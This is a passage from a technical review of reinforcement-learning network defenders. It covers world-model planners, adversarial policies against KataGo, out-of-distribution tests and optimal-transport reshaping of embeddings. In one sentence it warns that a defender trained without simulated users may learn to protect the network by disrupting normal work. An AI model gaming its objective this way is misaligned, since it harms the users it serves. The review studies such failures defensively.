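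Both findings make sense for a computer network. An attacker can lose access to Enterprise1 only if it has that access. No action exists halfway between "restore User1" and "restore User2", but a planner that treats the latent space as continuous can still pick that midpoint and assign it a high value. Ramamurthy and Dhir's policy avoids this problem because it selects an actual host and command, although the command may still fail in an unfamiliar state.

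To measure how much this affects performance, Ki and colleagues compared two ways of improving a policy in the latent space. One directly searches for the vector with the highest estimated value. The other, called LAPIS, learns only from changes that occurred in the data and keeps those with high value. They combined each with a policy that outputs a single vector and with one that can represent several separate options.

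| How the policy improves | Output | Success, one cube | Success, maze navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for the highest value | Single vector | 4% | 11% |
| Searches for the highest value | Several options | 5% | 5% |
| Learns from good changes in the data | Single vector | 36% | 43% |
| Learns from good changes in the data | Several options | 62% | 49% |

Staying close to the data accounted for most of the difference in performance. Representing several options also helped, presumably because a single output tends to fall between them, but it wasn't enough to make the policy that searched freely succeed. A further measurement supports the importance of staying close to the data. The researchers decoded a chosen vector, executed the movement, encoded the resulting change, and measured how far it was from the original vector. As they let the searching policy move further from the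 data in the maze, this distance grew and the policy succeeded far less often. A builder can take the same measurement in a network simulator.

Caution can also lower performance. On the maze in the table, a different method of choosing among candidates, using the same value estimates, reached 89%. Policies that depart further from typical behaviour in the data seem to do better on long routes.

Ki and colleagues also prove that improvements in the latent space carry over exactly to the physical robot if the policy uses only combinations of state and latent action from the data, each combination has a single outcome, the decoder finds an action that produces that outcome, and the physical system is deterministic. A network with an attacker in it is not deterministic. For nondeterministic systems, they prove a bound that grows with the mismatch between the predicted and actual next states.

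Even under these conditions, the best latent policy may not be the best real one, because actions with the same outcome share a latent action. In the cube task, 95% of the targets could be reached by at least two substantially different movements. In network defence, Remove and Restore can both clear an attacker with user access, but Restore carries a one-point penalty. If the latent action records only the outcome, the policy can't choose Remove over Restore to avoid that penalty. Adding the command to the representation would resolve this ambiguity.

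### Planners that exploit the errors of their world model

A world model allows a planner to try out many sequences of actions without executing them. But a planner that chooses the highest predicted value tends to choose actions whose value the model overestimates. For example, suppose that all 145 actions in CAGE Challenge 2 are equally good in some state. The model's value estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for 135 familiar actions and 3 for the ten that were rare in training. On average, the highest estimate among the familiar actions would be about 0.3 points too high, and the highest among the unfamiliar ones about 4.6 points too high. The planner would pick an unfamiliar action more than 99% of the time, although these make up only 7% of the list.

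Recent work treats this as a standard problem. *CriticJEPA* (2026), a paper on planning with learned models, compares it to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. It also cites an experiment with a two-level world model in which the planner exploited the upper level's errors. The survey *World Models* (2026) notes that a policy trained inside an inaccurate model can learn behaviour that works only there, so the problem can arise even without an explicit search.

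The proposed remedies either keep the planner near the data or improve the model where the planner goes:

- *Back on Track* (2026) draws its candidate actions from the neighbourhood of what the robot's normal policy would do. The planner doesn't try to finish the task, but looks for a way back to states from which the normal policy can finish it.
- *MODIP* (2026) trains its model on predictions over the whole planning horizon and gives late steps nearly the same weight as early ones, so that errors can't build up unnoticed.
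- *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes running the planner in the real environment, adding its failures to the training data, and then retraining both model and planner.

Searching for a way back to known states is especially relevant for a network defender, because in the earlier example a modest chance of returning to them helped more than halving the chance of leaving them. But keeping candidates close to the normal policy works only if that policy's actions are reasonable in the new state. If an attack requires an unusual response, such as isolating a subnet that the defender has never isolated, the planner may never consider it. Collecting failures avoids this restriction, but each failure on a live network is a successful attack, so most would have to come from a simulator that includes the new situation.

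### Opponents who look for the gaps

An intelligent opponent can search for situations in which a policy makes mistakes and then bring them about. In 2019, Adam Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this in simulated contests between humanoid robots. They held one robot's policy fixed and trained the other to beat it. The adversarial policies often won through strange postures and movements that confused the victim, rather than through skill at the game. During play, they could influence the victim only through their own movements, without access to its sensors or software. A network attacker can likewise influence a defender through its own actions on the network.

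Much stronger policies can also be vulnerable. The best Go programs are far better than any human and have trained from the start against strong opponents, namely copies of themselves. They also search ahead with the exact rules of the game, so they don't suffer from an inaccurate world model. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an adversary that defeats KataGo, one of the strongest of these programs. The adversary's most effective strategy is the cyclic attack, in which KataGo fails to recognise in time that a ring-shaped group of its own stones is in danger.

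One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat a range of superhuman programs without computer assistance. Training an adversary takes a very large number of games against a copy of the victim, and someone attacking a network may not have a copy of its defence policy. But once somebody has found a weakness, others may be able to use it by hand, even against different systems.

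KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to the program's training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then examined three defences: training the program on hand-constructed positions containing the weakness, alternating between training new adversaries and training the program against them, and replacing the program's neural network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the cyclic attack. As of 2024, even programs trained on many examples of one weakness had not learned to avoid it in general.

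Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be a favourable case, with fixed rules and excellent average play. A network defender faces changing software and users, and its average performance is less impressive. Go also allows an adversary unlimited practice, whereas a live network may detect or block an attacker after a few attempts, so the results don't predict how often a real attacker would succeed. They do show that, after training a defender on a known attack, the builder should freeze it and train a new attacker against it, because success against the old attack is weak evidence that the defender will withstand the next one.

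## Testing outside the training states: results for network defenders

To test a network defender outside its training states, a tester has to change something that stayed fixed during training, such as the order or number of hosts, the subnets and links, the attacker, the users' traffic or the alerts. The tester can also change the software, because most defenders have only run in a simulator. Some changes don't lead to unfamiliar states. For example, CAGE Challenge 4 generates a new network for each episode, so a defender trained on it can do well on a network it has never defended without leaving its training distribution.

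### Order of the hosts

Shuffling the host list is the easiest test to run. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, King, Bowman and Huang (2025) ran it on three defenders for CAGE Challenge 2. All three learned with PPO and use two rounds of message passing, but they treat the resulting host vectors differently.

- The fixed-order version joins the vectors end to end and passes them to an ordinary neural network.
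- The local version scores the actions on each host from that host's vector alone, with the same weights for every host.
- The attention version also gives each host's vector a summary of the whole network before scoring it.

After a shuffle of all the hosts, the scores of the local and attention versions changed by less than 2%. The fixed-order version fell from −57 to −1,951, and random actions score about −1,999. (The score adds up the average rewards for two attackers and three episode lengths.)

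The shuffling test mostly checks for bugs in the code of the local and attention versions, but nearly every shuffled state is new to the fixed-order version. That version also has a graph encoder, so a graph encoder alone doesn't make a policy ignore the order, and every layer after the encoder has to ignore it too.

### Number of hosts

Nyberg and Johnson trained graph defenders on a network of 13 hosts and tested them, without retraining, on three larger and three smaller ones. Those sizes never occurred in training, so the test states were truly new. For comparison, they trained a separate list-based policy for each of the seven networks, since such a policy fits only one size. (Their host counts seem to include three routers, since they give the full factory network as 16.)

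The list-based policies did better overall, with a total score of −78 against −113 for the best graph defender. Untrained policies scored −2,104. The share of episodes without any penalty varied a lot between sizes, as it did for the graph defender with four rounds of message passing:

| Hosts | Graph defender, trained on 13 hosts | List-based policy, trained at each size |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 49% |
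| 15 | 4% | 0% |
| 14 | 44% | 77% |
| 13 | 34% | 50% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 34% | 0% |
| 10 | 89% | 100% |

Unfamiliar sizes explain only part of the gap. On 13 hosts, where both had trained, the list-based policy already led by 50% to 34%. Retraining was also quick in this case. A list-based policy took about 4 minutes to train and a graph defender about 40, so training all seven list-based policies took less time than training one graph defender. However, retraining for a new size requires knowing that size in advance.

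The graph defenders also couldn't use decoys. Nyberg and Johnson removed them from the available actions because the graph doesn't distinguish between hosts that need different decoys. Whether a decoy works depends on the host's operating system and open ports, which the simulator's four bits per host don't record. A list-based policy can learn which decoys work on a host from the host's position in the list, which the graph doesn't include.

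King and colleagues kept decoys by adding the operating system, open ports and suspicious files to the graph. Adding or removing a single host in CAGE Challenge 2 then made little difference in most cases. However, removing an enterprise server hurt the local version, which rarely defended the user subnet, probably because it lacked the view of the whole network needed to set priorities. Both versions did clearly worse with eight extra user machines. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because an attacker can take more hosts on a larger network and the defender loses points for each one. Measuring how much would require a comparison with a defender trained on the larger network, like those that Nyberg and Johnson trained.

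Masukawa and colleagues tested CyberWorld on networks of 15 to 100 hosts, but trained it from scratch at each size, so they measured how training scales and didn't test whether a trained defender copes with a larger network. CyberWorld defends by placing and removing decoys. The researchers gave its world model the same information in five forms: a list of features for each host, a graph, the list and graph together, text, and the list and text together with the extra task of reconstructing an image of the network. They counted a run as successful if its average reward over ten episodes exceeded that of a simple rule that sets up decoys and then stops.

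Against an attacker that steals data and chooses its targets along the network's links, the graph succeeded in all three runs on 15 hosts, while the other two numeric forms, the list and the combination of list and graph, each succeeded in two. Text also succeeded in all three, in about half as many steps as the graph. Against another link-following attacker, which takes servers down, the graph succeeded in two runs and the list in three. If every run had a 70% chance of success, three successes out of three would occur 34% of the time and two out of three 44%, so chance could easily explain these differences in success.

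Masukawa and colleagues report that successful runs needed about the same number of episodes at every network size. But fewer runs succeeded on larger networks. The counts below are out of 12 runs, three for each of four attackers.

| Hosts | Successful runs with the list | Successful runs with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 25 | 12 | 12 |
| 50 | 7 | 9 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 |

Every run had 52,500 steps, and episodes are longer on larger networks, so the defenders on 100-host networks trained for fewer episodes. More training might have helped them.

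### Subnets and links

King and colleagues tested new layouts most directly in Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator with randomly wired networks. They trained each defender on a single random network and tested it on 50 others of the same size, generated by the same random procedure. A score of 1 means that the attacker never took a host.

Two of the baselines come from ACD-G, which Collyer, Andrew and Hodges published in 2022. One uses a plain list of hosts, and the other adds information from the graph but compresses it into a vector before the policy receives it. A third baseline, by Doorman and colleagues, processes the graph directly and uses sum pooling.

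| Defender | 10 hosts | 20 hosts | 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACD-G, list | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| ACD-G, graph information | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Doorman and colleagues | 0.74 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| King and colleagues, fixed order | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| King and colleagues, local | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| King and colleagues, attention | 0.82 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

Graph information alone didn't reliably help ACD-G. The local and attention versions did far better than ACD-G on 40-host networks, but the local version barely beat it on 10-host networks. King and colleagues suggest that larger training networks produce more varied observations, which make the policy more general. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since each defender trained on only one network.

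They then moved the two defenders trained on 40 hosts to networks of other sizes. The attention version stayed nearly perfect up to 50 hosts but declined faster than the local version on larger networks. A plausible cause is that the attention version chooses its actions using a pooled summary, which depends on all the hosts at once, while the local version does not.

On CAGE Challenge 2, they also used a scenario from an earlier study that opens paths from every machine in one subnet to two hosts in another. They report that even their fixed-order version did better than earlier defenders across this scenario and two mild reorderings, but they don't give separate figures for the added paths. None of their tests cut off a whole subnet without warning, which is Ramamurthy and Dhir's example of a large shift.

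In CAGE Challenge 4, the defender itself can block traffic between subnets, so such states can occur in training. Each episode also randomly gives each subnet between one and six servers and between three and ten user machines. King and colleagues entered five separately trained copies of the attention version, one for each part of the network, and came fifth, ahead of every other entry that didn't rely on hand-written rules. Dudman and Bull also tested their defender, which has an embedding of 70 numbers, on this challenge, and report that a single trained policy can defend segments of different sizes and layouts. Both results are good evidence that a graph encoder can handle a varied training distribution, but weak evidence about networks outside that distribution.

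### Attacker behaviour

King and colleagues slowed down the two scripted attackers in CAGE Challenge 2, B-line and Meander, by making them skip half their turns at random. In the worst case, the Cardiff defender's penalty grew to about 21 times its previous size. That defender has one policy for each attacker and a hand-written rule for choosing between them, and the rule misclassified the slowed Meander attacker as B-line. Because that rule caused the failure, the result doesn't show how a learned embedding responds to new behaviour.

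The fixed-order version of King and colleagues did about as well as before against slow Meander, or slightly better, and its penalty against slow B-line fell by half. But the same version became almost useless when the hosts changed places, so doing well on one kind of test is poor evidence about another. The comparison with Cardiff isn't entirely fair, because King and colleagues' graph contains more information about each host. The slow attackers also take the same actions as the normal ones, so most of the individual states may have occurred in training, with only their timing new.

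Switching from one script to the other is a harder test. B-line takes the shortest route, so a defender trained against it rarely encounters a network in which the attacker controls most of a subnet, as Meander tries to. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, measured the effect in MiniCAGE, a reimplementation of CAGE Challenge 2:

| Trained against | Tested against B-line | Tested against Meander | Tested against a mixture |
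|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
| Both | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The defender trained against B-line lost more than five times as many points against Meander as against B-line. The defender trained against Meander did poorly even against Meander, which suggests it hadn't learned its own task well. Training against varied attackers, which McFadden and colleagues recommend, had only a small benefit here. On the mixture, the defender trained against both scored −60.2 and the B-line specialist −61.4, with overlapping confidence intervals. The two differ mainly in where they lose points. In King and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the defender trained against both scripts did slightly better against Meander than one trained against Meander alone.

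Masukawa and colleagues prove a bound on how much a fixed defender's value can change when the attacker's strategy changes from $c$ to $c'$:

$$|V_c-V_{c'}|\le\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D,$$

where $D$ is the largest difference between the two attackers' action probabilities in any state, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Two values can never differ by more than $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ anyway, so the bound is informative only if $D$ is below $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. With the $\gamma$ of 0.997 that CyberWorld uses, this is about 0.003. A real change of strategy will almost always exceed that, so the bound can't replace a test.

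CyberWorld has not been tested outside its training states. Its reported rewards against each attacker come from training against that same attacker. Defenders trained against scripted attackers have lost much of their reward against trained attackers. Masukawa and colleagues also cite their own earlier work, in which small language models found and exploited blind spots in leading defenders.

### From simulator to real software

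A simulator differs from a live network in its hosts, software, users and attackers, which Hicks and colleagues call the virtualisation gap. It also differs in how it divides events into steps, which they include in the modelling gap, along with the choice of observations, actions and rewards. In a live network, the attacker and defender don't take turns, packets arrive late or out of order, and hundreds of processes run at once.

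McFadden and colleagues measured how much turn order matters. They kept the network and the available actions the same and changed only who moves first in each step.

| Order in training | Tested with defender first | Tested with attacker first | Tested with random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender first | −17.2 | −72.7 | −45.5 |
| Attacker first | −21.0 | −15.8 | −18.3 |
| Random | −19.9 | −28.4 | −24.6 |

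Training with the defender moving first, the usual order, produced the most fragile policy. This is probably because that defender acts on current information, whereas an attacker that goes first can move between the defender's observation and its response. A defender trained with the attacker first has learned to allow for outdated information, and its performance drops little when the information is current. It also did better under random order than the defender trained on random order. Changing the turn order is an easy test for builders to run before they move to real software.

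*FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) avoids the transfer from a simulator by training the defender on an emulated network, which runs real operating systems and services on virtual machines. The network has eight hosts, four types of real vulnerability and automated users who browse, query databases and transfer files. The defender can isolate or reboot a host, raise its logging level, set up decoys or wait. It acts every five seconds, and an episode has 100 steps. Eight copies of the network running for three days could produce at most about 4,100 episodes, so the defender learns a world model and trains mostly inside that model.

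The two attackers follow scripts. The avoidant one leaves a host at the first sign of a decoy, and the enticed one continues if the target looks valuable enough. The rewards below are averages over five training runs.

| Defender | Avoidant attacker | Enticed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| FOE-Dreamer | −48 | −38 |
| World model without its two additions | −78 | −58 |
| Rainbow | −102 | −76 |
| IQN | −118 | −84 |
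| Hand-written rules | −138 | −88 |
| No action | −178 | −285 |

FOE-Dreamer lost about half as many points as Rainbow and IQN, which are standard learning methods without a world model. Nearly half of its advantage over Rainbow came from having a world model. The rest came from separating the effects of users from those of the defender's actions, and from a component that infers the attacker's behaviour. That component trained on a record of the attacker's true actions, which the baselines didn't receive and which a production network wouldn't normally provide. The defender needs this record only during training.

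All the test attackers came from the same two scripts used in training. Du and Kiekintveld exclude attackers that adapt to the defender, and state that they haven't shown that the defenders' training transfers to new kinds of attacker. Their experiment is therefore evidence that defenders can be trained on real software, but it doesn't measure how they behave in unfamiliar states. Nor does it measure how much performance is lost on leaving a simulator, since none of the defenders trained in one. It did show some details that simulators tend to omit. Isolating a host took less than a second, but a reboot took between two and six seconds and could still be running when the next observation arrived.

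Du and Kiekintveld illustrate the size of the simulator gap with a 66% success rate for policies trained in simulation and run on a matching emulator. The figure comes from Standen and colleagues' original 2021 report on CybORG, the software behind the CAGE challenges. It predates CAGE Challenge 2 and all the graph defenders described above, so it doesn't show how well those would transfer. Measuring the gap also requires the policies' success rate in the simulator. The drop would be 34 percentage points if they succeeded 100% of the time in simulation, but only four if they succeeded 70% of the time. Repeating the measurement is difficult because the public version of CybORG contains only the simulator, and its developers told Nyberg and Johnson that work on the emulator had ended.

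### User traffic and missing alerts

Defenders have been tested much less on changes in user traffic than on changes in hosts and attackers. Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained without simulated users may learn to protect the network by disrupting normal work. In CAGE Challenge 4, a defender loses points for such disruption because the reward depends on whether users can do their jobs. Including users in training doesn't show how a defender performs when those users' habits change.

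FOE-Dreamer comes closer to answering this. Du and Kiekintveld used two traffic patterns, one in which users act independently at each step and one with long bursts of activity. A linear probe explained 72% to 79% of the variation in user activity from the part of the embedding meant to represent it, and 14% to 18% from the part meant to represent the effects of the defender's actions. But when traffic changed from quiet to busy mid-episode, this separation became unreliable until the burst ended. Du and Kiekintveld don't report how a defender trained on one pattern performs on the other. This is worth testing, because new background processes more than doubled a PPO defender's cost in Hammar and colleagues' testbed.

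The evidence has a bigger gap on missing alerts, because King and colleagues, Nyberg and Johnson, Masukawa and colleagues, and Du and Kiekintveld all test with the same sources of alerts as in training. Their defenders do have incomplete information. On the emulated network, for instance, an attacker can rewrite a scheduled script without triggering an alert until the script next runs. But the same delay was present in training, so the policy could learn to allow for it.

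A sensor that fails later is different because a host without an alert looks the same to the defender, and has the same embedding, but is more likely to be compromised. Suppose 5% of hosts are compromised, and a sensor detects 90% of compromises and never raises a false alarm. The probability that a host without an alert is compromised is then 0.005/0.955, or about 0.5%. If an update reduces the detection rate to 50%, the probability rises to 0.025/0.975, or about 2.6%, about five times as high. This is another silent failure, and it gets worse if the attacker knows which alerts have stopped working.

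A simple test is to delete a random share of alerts, then all alerts from one sensor, then all alerts for one type of attack, and compare the rewards. CyberWheel, the simulator behind CyberWorld, already lets users configure the detectors.

### Quality of the evidence

McFadden and colleagues checked 66 papers on reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, published between 2018 and 2025, for 11 methodological pitfalls. They found an average of 5.8 per paper and at least two in every paper. This average includes partial cases, such as a paper that reports only some of its training settings. The average for pitfalls that the reviewers classed as fully present is about 3.0.

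Only seven of the 66 papers are about autonomous network defence. The others cover tasks such as intrusion detection and malware. The review also excludes systems with several cooperating defenders, which is the format of CAGE Challenge 4, and McFadden and colleagues don't publish the results for individual papers. The averages therefore describe the wider field and can't be used to judge whether a particular defender's results are sound.

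Several of the pitfalls bear directly on tests in unfamiliar states:

| Pitfall | Papers affected, fully or partly |
|---|---|
| No clear evidence that training had settled on a stable policy | 71.2% |
| Too little analysis of variation between training runs | 66.7% |
| Hidden information treated as if the defender could observe it | 60.6% |
| Changes in attackers, networks or software not adequately handled | 54.6% |
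| Oversimplified environment | 40.9% |

Variation between training runs matters especially when testing on new states, because two policies can score equally well on familiar states and respond very differently to new ones. McFadden and colleagues recommend at least five training runs, and 20 or more for stronger claims. They used 20 in their comparison of training settings on MiniCAGE. Du and Kiekintveld used five, and Masukawa and colleagues used three. More test episodes can't replace more training runs, because even a thousand episodes with one trained policy give a precise estimate only for that policy. They can't show whether another policy, trained in the same way from a different random start, would fail on the same new network.

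## Reshaping the embedding with optimal transport

Ramamurthy and Dhir propose handling embeddings that fall outside the known regions by adding a stage between the encoder and the policy. This stage moves every embedding into the cube $[0,1]^d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. Training is supposed to spread the embeddings of the training states evenly over the cube, which would leave no empty regions. They conclude that any embedding in the cube will be "an experience that the agent is trained to defend". The method comes from image generation, where it is used to solve a different problem.

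### Why transport maps jump

Optimal transport starts from a source distribution $\mu$ and a target distribution $\nu$ with the same total mass. A transport map $T$ sends each source point $x$ to a target point $T(x)$ in such a way that the mass arriving in every region matches $\nu$. If moving one unit of mass from $x$ to $y$ costs $c(x,y)$, the optimal map minimises

$$\int c\big(x,T(x)\big)\,d\mu(x).$$

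Suppose the source is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. The target has half its mass spread evenly over $[0,0.2]$ and the other half over $[0.8,1]$, like two clusters of embeddings with a gap between them. With squared distance as the cost, the optimal map keeps the points in order:

$$T(x)=\begin{cases}0.4x & \text{for } x<0.5\\ 0.4x+0.6 & \text{for } x>0.5.\end{cases}$$

Just below the midpoint $T$ is 0.2 and just above it 0.8, so the map jumps by 0.6.

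Choosing a different map wouldn't help, because a continuous map sends an interval to an interval and this target is in two pieces. Standard neural networks represent only continuous maps, so they can only approximate $T$. Suppose a network covers both pieces and its slope is at most 10. Its output can't go from 0.2 to 0.8 over a stretch of inputs shorter than 0.6/10 = 0.06, so at least 6% of the inputs land in the gap. Raising the slope limit to 100 lowers this minimum to 0.6%, but no finite limit lowers it to zero.

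*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proves similar limits for a Gaussian source in any number of dimensions. If the target is an equal mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and centres a distance $D$ apart, any map that reproduces it exactly has a Lipschitz constant of at least $\exp(D^2/8)$. This bound is about 90 for $D=6$ and about 270,000 for $D=10$.

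A target in one piece can also cause jumps if it is non-convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points can pass outside it. Lei, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Mode Collapse and Regularity of Optimal Transportation Maps*, computed the optimal map from a rectangle to a dumbbell shape and found that it is discontinuous along two curves. The theorem they cite establishes that jumps occur for some distributions on a non-convex target, which is weaker than their statement that a non-convex target makes the map discontinuous. For a convex target, a theorem by Luis Caffarelli rules out jumps, provided the densities are neither zero nor infinite anywhere on the two regions.

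When the transport minimizes squared distance, the optimal map is the slope of a convex function called the Brenier potential. In the example, the potential is $0.2x^2$ up to the midpoint and $0.2x^2+0.6x-0.3$ beyond it. The two formulas are equal at 0.5, so the potential is continuous, but its slope jumps there from 0.2 to 0.8. A program can therefore store the potential and recover the jump exactly from its slope.

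### Mode collapse and mode mixture

Image generators turn random noise into new pictures, and the jump explains two of their common faults. *Convex Smoothed Autoencoder-Optimal Transport model* (Mustafi, 2021) illustrates both with handwritten digits. In mode collapse, the generator misses a whole cluster and, for example, never produces a 6. In mode mixture, it produces outputs between two clusters, such as a shape that is part 5 and part 6. In the one-dimensional example, the map $0.2x$ covers only the left piece, which is mode collapse, while the continuous map with slope 10 produces mixtures.

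Lei and colleagues add a third possibility, that training never converges. They also found a mixture in a model trained on photographs of faces. When they moved the input in a straight line through the noise cube, from a point that produced a boy with brown eyes to one that produced a girl with blue eyes, the model generated a face with one brown eye and one blue eye along the way.

Ramamurthy and Dhir say they use optimal transport because of collapse and mixture. But both are faults of a map from noise to data, and their policy depends on a map in the opposite direction.

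### How AE-OT works

They adapt AE-OT, which An, Guo and colleagues (*AE-OT*, 2020) developed for images. An earlier version by Liu, Guo and colleagues (*Latent Space Optimal Transport for Generative Models*, 2018) already trained an autoencoder first and then kept it fixed. A one-dimensional example with four training images shows the steps.

1. An autoencoder compresses each training image into a latent code. Suppose that the four codes are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.

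2. The algorithm divides the noise cube into one cell per code, all of equal volume. To do this it gives every code $y_i$ a plane whose slope is the code and whose height $h_i$ can vary. The potential is the highest plane at each point,

$$u_h(x)=\max_i\big(\langle x,y_i\rangle+h_i\big),$$

and the cell of a code is the region where its plane is on top. The algorithm draws random points, counts how many land in each cell, lowers the planes of cells that are too large and raises those of cells that are too small. Here the cells end up as the four quarters of the interval.

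3. The semi-discrete map sends every point in a cell to that cell's code. It is called semi-discrete because the source is continuous and the target is a finite set of points. At this stage it can only reproduce training codes.

4. To obtain new codes, the algorithm interpolates linearly between the centres of neighbouring cells, here 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The point 0.25 lies halfway between the first two centres and goes to 0.1, a new code inside the left cluster. But the point 0.5 goes to 0.5, in the middle of the gap, and so does everything between 0.375 and 0.625 land in the gap, which is a quarter of the interval.

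5. The algorithm therefore looks for places where neighbouring planes meet at a sharp angle and abandons any noise point near them. In the example the slope rises by 0.6 at the middle boundary and by 0.2 at the other two, so a suitable threshold catches only the middle one.

An and colleagues describe the extended map as globally continuous, but they also explain that it keeps its jumps where codes are sparse. A follow-up, *AE-OT-GAN* (An, Guo and colleagues, 2020), calls it discontinuous. Its version of the map interpolates only between codes closer than a threshold $\varepsilon$, and otherwise returns the code of the cell. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the point 0.45 goes to 0.2 and 0.55 goes to 0.8. The paper includes a theorem that the generated codes are within $2\varepsilon$ of the true latent distribution, measured by optimal transport, if the training codes cover that distribution densely.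 For a network defender, this condition fails in exactly the states that never came up in training.

As a generator, AE-OT works as intended. On an artificial dataset with 25 clusters, it found all 25, and 99.8% of its samples lay within three standard deviations of a cluster. A standard generative adversarial network found 17.3 clusters on average, and 94.8% of its samples were that close. But transport can't make up for a poor autoencoder. On photographs of faces, AE-OT had an error score of 68.4 (lower is better), and the autoencoder alone had 67.5. With a more capable decoder, the score fell to 28.6.

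Mustafi objects that the threshold in step 5 is hard to interpret and tune, and that the method wastes computation on points it then throws away. The bigger problem with this step for a defender is having to act on whatever state the network is in, whereas an image generator can discard a point and draw another.

### Ramamurthy and Dhir's version

Their method replaces images with network graphs and uses two maps. The map from the cube to the latent codes follows AE-OT, and a decoder can turn its output into a graph. The map from the latent codes to the cube is an ordinary feedforward neural network, $h_\psi$. At run time, the defender uses only the encoder, $h_\psi$ and the policy. The cells, the interpolation and the decoder affect it only through training.

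Training combines up to four losses:

- $\mathcal L_{\text{MSE}}$ adds up the distances between $h_\psi(z_i)$ and $x_i$, where $x_i$ is the point in the cube that belongs to the latent code $z_i$. It trains $h_\psi$ to reverse the transport map.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{FGW}}$ is the average transport cost between points in the cube and the codes to which the semi-discrete map sends them.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}$ is the usual PPO loss, which depends on the reward.
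- $\mathcal L_{\text{AE}}$ measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the sample graphs.

The three variants combine them as follows.

| Variant | Encoder | Losses | When the encoder learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Message passing, with a feedforward network for the node features | MSE + FGW + PPO | Together with the policy |
| M2 | Graph transformer | MSE + FGW + PPO | Together with the policy |
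| M3 | Graph transformer, same number of parameters as M2 | AE + FGW + MSE, then PPO | Before the policy, then frozen |

FGW stands for the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance, which Titouan Vayer and colleagues introduced in 2018 for graphs whose nodes have features. It matches the nodes of one graph with those of another and charges for differences in features and in structure:

$$d=\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,d(a_i,b_j)+\alpha\,\big|C_1(i,k)-C_2(j,l)\big|\Big]\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{kl}.$$

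Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the share of the total mass that the matching assigns to the pair formed by node $i$ of the first graph and node $j$ of the second. The features of these nodes are $a_i$ and $b_j$. $C_1(i,k)$ describes how nodes $i$ and $k$ relate within the first graph, for example by the number of links between them, and $C_2$ does the same for the second. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much structure counts compared with features.

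In the earlier chain of User4, the user subnet and the enterprise subnet, each node has a third of the mass. If the attacker compromises User4, one feature changes by 1 and the distance from the clean chain is $(1-\alpha)/3$. If somebody instead connects User4 directly to the enterprise subnet, the path between them shrinks from two links to one and the distance is $2\alpha/9$. For $\alpha=0.5$, these distances are 0.17 and 0.11. On a network with 1,000 nodes, each node has a thousandth of the mass, so one compromise would give a distance of only 0.0005 with the same $\alpha$. The FGW distance therefore dilutes a single compromise just as mean pooling does. It also ignores rewards, so it doesn't distinguish urgent differences from harmless ones.

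The paper leaves two gaps for anyone rebuilding the method. The transport cost has to compare a point in the cube with a latent code, but the FGW distance compares two graphs, and the paper doesn't explain how to turn a point in the cube into a graph. Decoding both into graphs would be one way. The construction with planes also relies on squared distance as the cost. With a different cost, the cells may not have flat boundaries, and the slope of the potential no longer gives the optimal map.

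### What the cube does to unfamiliar embeddings

In the one-dimensional example, the reverse map takes the two clusters back to the interval from 0 to 1:

$$S(y)=\begin{cases}2.5y & \text{for } 0\le y\le 0.2\\ 2.5y-1.5 & \text{for } 0.8\le y\le 1.\end{cases}$$

This map is continuous, consistent with Caffarelli's theorem, because an interval is convex. It sends both 0.2 and 0.8 to 0.5, so the transport stage gives the policy the same input for two states from different topologies that the encoder had placed 0.6 apart. In more dimensions, the edges of the clusters would meet along a surface, and a smooth policy would have to treat states just either side of it alike, even where they need different actions.

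Now suppose somebody isolates a subnet and the new state has the embedding 0.5, in the middle of the gap and 0.3 from the nearest training embedding. The transport problem doesn't determine where this embedding goes, because no training state was there. But if the map keeps points in order, it can only send 0.5, and everything else in the gap, to 0.5. The policy then gets an input from the middle of its training range, which doesn't reflect the original distance of 0.3.

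The same action may still be wrong. If the policy has learned to protect Enterprise1 whenever its input is near 0.5, it will do so here too, although the attacker might now be able to reach the operational server only through Enterprise2. The coordinates in the cube depend only on the embedding, so they can't add information about the network that the embedding lacks. The earlier argument about networks A and B, which are identical in training but need opposite actions afterwards, also applies. In Ramamurthy and Dhir's favourable diagram, every action ends in a known region. A transport stage can make this true of the vectors while the network itself is in a state that training never included.

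Moving a new state's embedding towards familiar ones sometimes helps the policy. When an idle fourteenth machine joins the factory network, for example, the policy should carry on as before, but a vector far outside its training range could make it behave erratically. Whether the move helps or harms depends on whether the new state requires the same action as the states it moves towards, which the transport losses don't measure.

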